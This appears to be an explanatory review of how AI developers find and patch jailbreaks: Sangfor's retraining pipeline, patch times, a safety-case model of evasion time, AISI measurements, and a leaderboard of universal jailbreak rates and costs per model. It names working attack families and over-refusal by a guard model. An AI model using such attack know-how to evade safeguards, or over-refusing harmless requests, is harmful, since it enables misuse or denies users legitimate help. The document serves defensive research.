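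Detectors that look for unusual prompts have a different gap, since they can miss new attacks written in ordinary language. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard model that updates itself on prompts unlike its training data. In its developers' tests, it fully blocked new jailbreaks after a median of two updates. But when Ming and colleagues gave it two new kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, the detector never flagged them, so the guard model never adapted.

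Bug bounties can uncover attacks that monitoring misses. However an attack is found, the developer needs to reproduce it before patching it, preferably many times, to measure its success rate.

Sangfor next generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak, it puts the harmless requests in the same disguise as the harmful ones, so the model learns not to block a prompt for the disguise alone. Peng and colleagues' training data had no such examples.

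They seem to help. Sangfor's original model already caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the patch, it caught 98% of the harmful prompts and blocked 2% of the harmless ones. For this attack family, the main fault was over-refusal, which a developer who tracked only the attack success rate would have missed.

Before release, the new model must have an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may not fall by more than 5 points. Each version starts from the base model and trains on the examples kept from every earlier round, which helps it retain the old patches. The table gives the scores for six threats in the order Sangfor patched them.

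| Threat | Original model | Just before its own patch | Just after | After all six patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 73 | – | 97 | 96 |
| Misinformation about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Role play | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

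The old threats didn't return. No score ended more than 0.6 points below its level just after its own patch, although the release rule would have allowed a drop of almost 5 points in every round. The release decisions appear to have used these same test scores, so the results may slightly overstate how well the patches held up.

The patches gave little protection against later threats. On average, the earlier patches together raised a threat's score by about 7 points, and its own patch raised it by another 36. This would be expected if each patch is narrow, and it means Sangfor depends on continuing to find new threats.

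The fifth update shows how such a process can overfit unnoticed. Sangfor added a second round of training, which raised the scores for all five threats patched by then, but the score for requests in mathematical symbols, which it had not yet patched, fell from 73 to 69. With only one training run, the drop could be due to chance. However, the release rule could not have caught a real decline, because it checks only known threats. Adding a held-out attack family to the release check would fix this.

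### How fast developers patch

Ming and colleagues report that a patch takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when the security team did everything by hand. These figures count from when the team confirms the attack, so they exclude any time it went unnoticed. Between April and June 2026, the process handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. Sangfor passed that attack to its security team.

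Other published fix times are harder to interpret. In September 2025, OpenAI described an attack on ChatGPT Agent that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. But the attack combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, and a developer can often fix a software flaw without changing how the model behaves. That fix time may therefore be a poor guide to how long it takes to patch a jailbreak.

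Developers rarely publish how often patched attacks start working again, so Sangfor's table is unusual in showing this at all.

### How to test the patching process

A developer can measure how much harder patching makes an attacker's work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how this measurement could fit into a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm over weeks or months. The developer collects jailbreaks from its output classifiers, the internet and a bounty program, and updates its models with them every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market once they become cheap enough for a novice.

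Hired testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long this takes. Suppose a novice needs answers to r requests and would make Q requests per day with no safeguards in the way. If E(r) is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards, then

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days.

In this model, the safeguards make the harmful project take longer without making it impossible, and the developer estimates how many people would give up as a result.

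The breadth of each patch still matters when patching is fast, as an invented example shows. A novice attacker needs 60 answers and can use three per day, so the project takes 20 days. Finding a jailbreak takes seven hours. Without patching, the attacker spends those seven hours only once. If a daily patch forces the attacker to find a new jailbreak from scratch each time, the total rises to 140 hours. But if the attacker can get around each patch with a ten-minute change to the old jailbreak, the total is only about ten hours.

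Ordinary testing would estimate this poorly because a tester who finds a jailbreak could use it on every request in the set before the next daily update, whereas a real novice would still need help on later days. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch every 24 hours or after a tester gets three answers, whichever comes first. The limit is three because they assume a novice could use no more than that in a day.

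If testers find few jailbreaks, there will be few patches to measure. The developer then edits a successful jailbreak into several variants, gives each to a different tester, and treats each as a separate trial of the patching process. This gives a better estimate of how the process handles variants of that jailbreak, but it doesn't show how the process handles unrelated attacks, just as adding prompts from the same attack family can't replace testing more families.

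Clymer and colleagues let the developer train on the testers' attacks only through the normal patching process, so that the safeguards don't overfit to those attacks.

Daily patching may fail, so the developer also commits to bringing the risk down within a month, by restricting access to the model if necessary. In one simulation of a universal jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the limit, which would leave enough time. But that figure depends on example values, and Clymer and colleagues describe the whole calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

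### How long the next jailbreak takes to find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with their developers' cooperation, has published some of the few measurements of how long skilled attackers need to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than seven hours on the second. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of safeguards and greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks, though it had still found one in every system it had tested.

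The expert used an already public attack on the first system but had to develop a new one for the second, so the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours could come largely from patches against known attacks. The comparison also covers only two systems, with one result for each.

The time needed to jailbreak a model varies a good deal within the same period. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure and says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenses improve. A defense that takes today's testers seven hours to break may therefore be stronger than one that took seven hours a year ago.

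The figures from 2026 don't show a clear trend. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The earlier figure of seven hours was for biology, so the two don't show a decline. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

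Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate the cost in money instead. In July 2026, they tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four leading models, along with 500 chosen by experts. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, chosen by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
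|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with AISI's results. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, while AISI's testers could keep changing their methods. OpenAI had also blocked the attacks AISI reported before launch. The leaderboard is a static test, and its results for these two models show good resistance to combinations of known techniques.

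The leaderboard also shows uneven progress between two versions of Grok. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found about as many on the newer model as on the older one, or more. Whatever xAI changed seems to have helped only in biology.

### When patching is not enough

Patching works best when each failure does little damage and an attacker needs many answers over a long period. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on it where a single answer could directly cause serious harm, because even a one-hour response would come too late. Clymer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about harms that need few requests or only a few days, and leave such cases as an open problem.

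The developer also has to recognize a successful attack before it can start patching it. RapidResponseBench assumes that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after sending it, even if checking is too slow to block the answer in time. That assumption is reasonable for many plain answers, but less so when the answer is in a cipher or when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts.

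Developers can't make users install a patch for a model with public weights. As AISI notes, the developer no longer hosts the model, and anyone running a copy can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off separate filters. A later version may be safer, but the old one remains available.

Attackers may also hold back their best methods. The 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that someone with a strong jailbreak might save it for a more capable model. The essay supports this with a simple model. Suppose the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months, and its value grows by one unit each time AI capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting t months is then

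2^(-t/h) × (1 + t/τ),

which is highest at

t = h / ln 2 - τ,

or at zero if that number is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months as the doubling time. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should then wait about 13 months, and one whose jailbreak has a half-life of less than about three months should use it immediately.

This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured how many attackers behave this way. The half-life is also a guess. The essay cites an estimated median of about five years before others discover and disclose an unknown software flaw, but jailbreaks may not last nearly as long because developers replace models often.

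If the argument is right, the attacks a developer sees today are weaker than the ones it will face later, and a good patching record is weak evidence of how well it will handle those. Patching faster wouldn't necessarily persuade an attacker to use a jailbreak now instead of saving it, because it shortens the jailbreak's useful life after first use, whether that comes now or next year. To make waiting less attractive, the developer has to find unused jailbreaks through its own testing and bounties.
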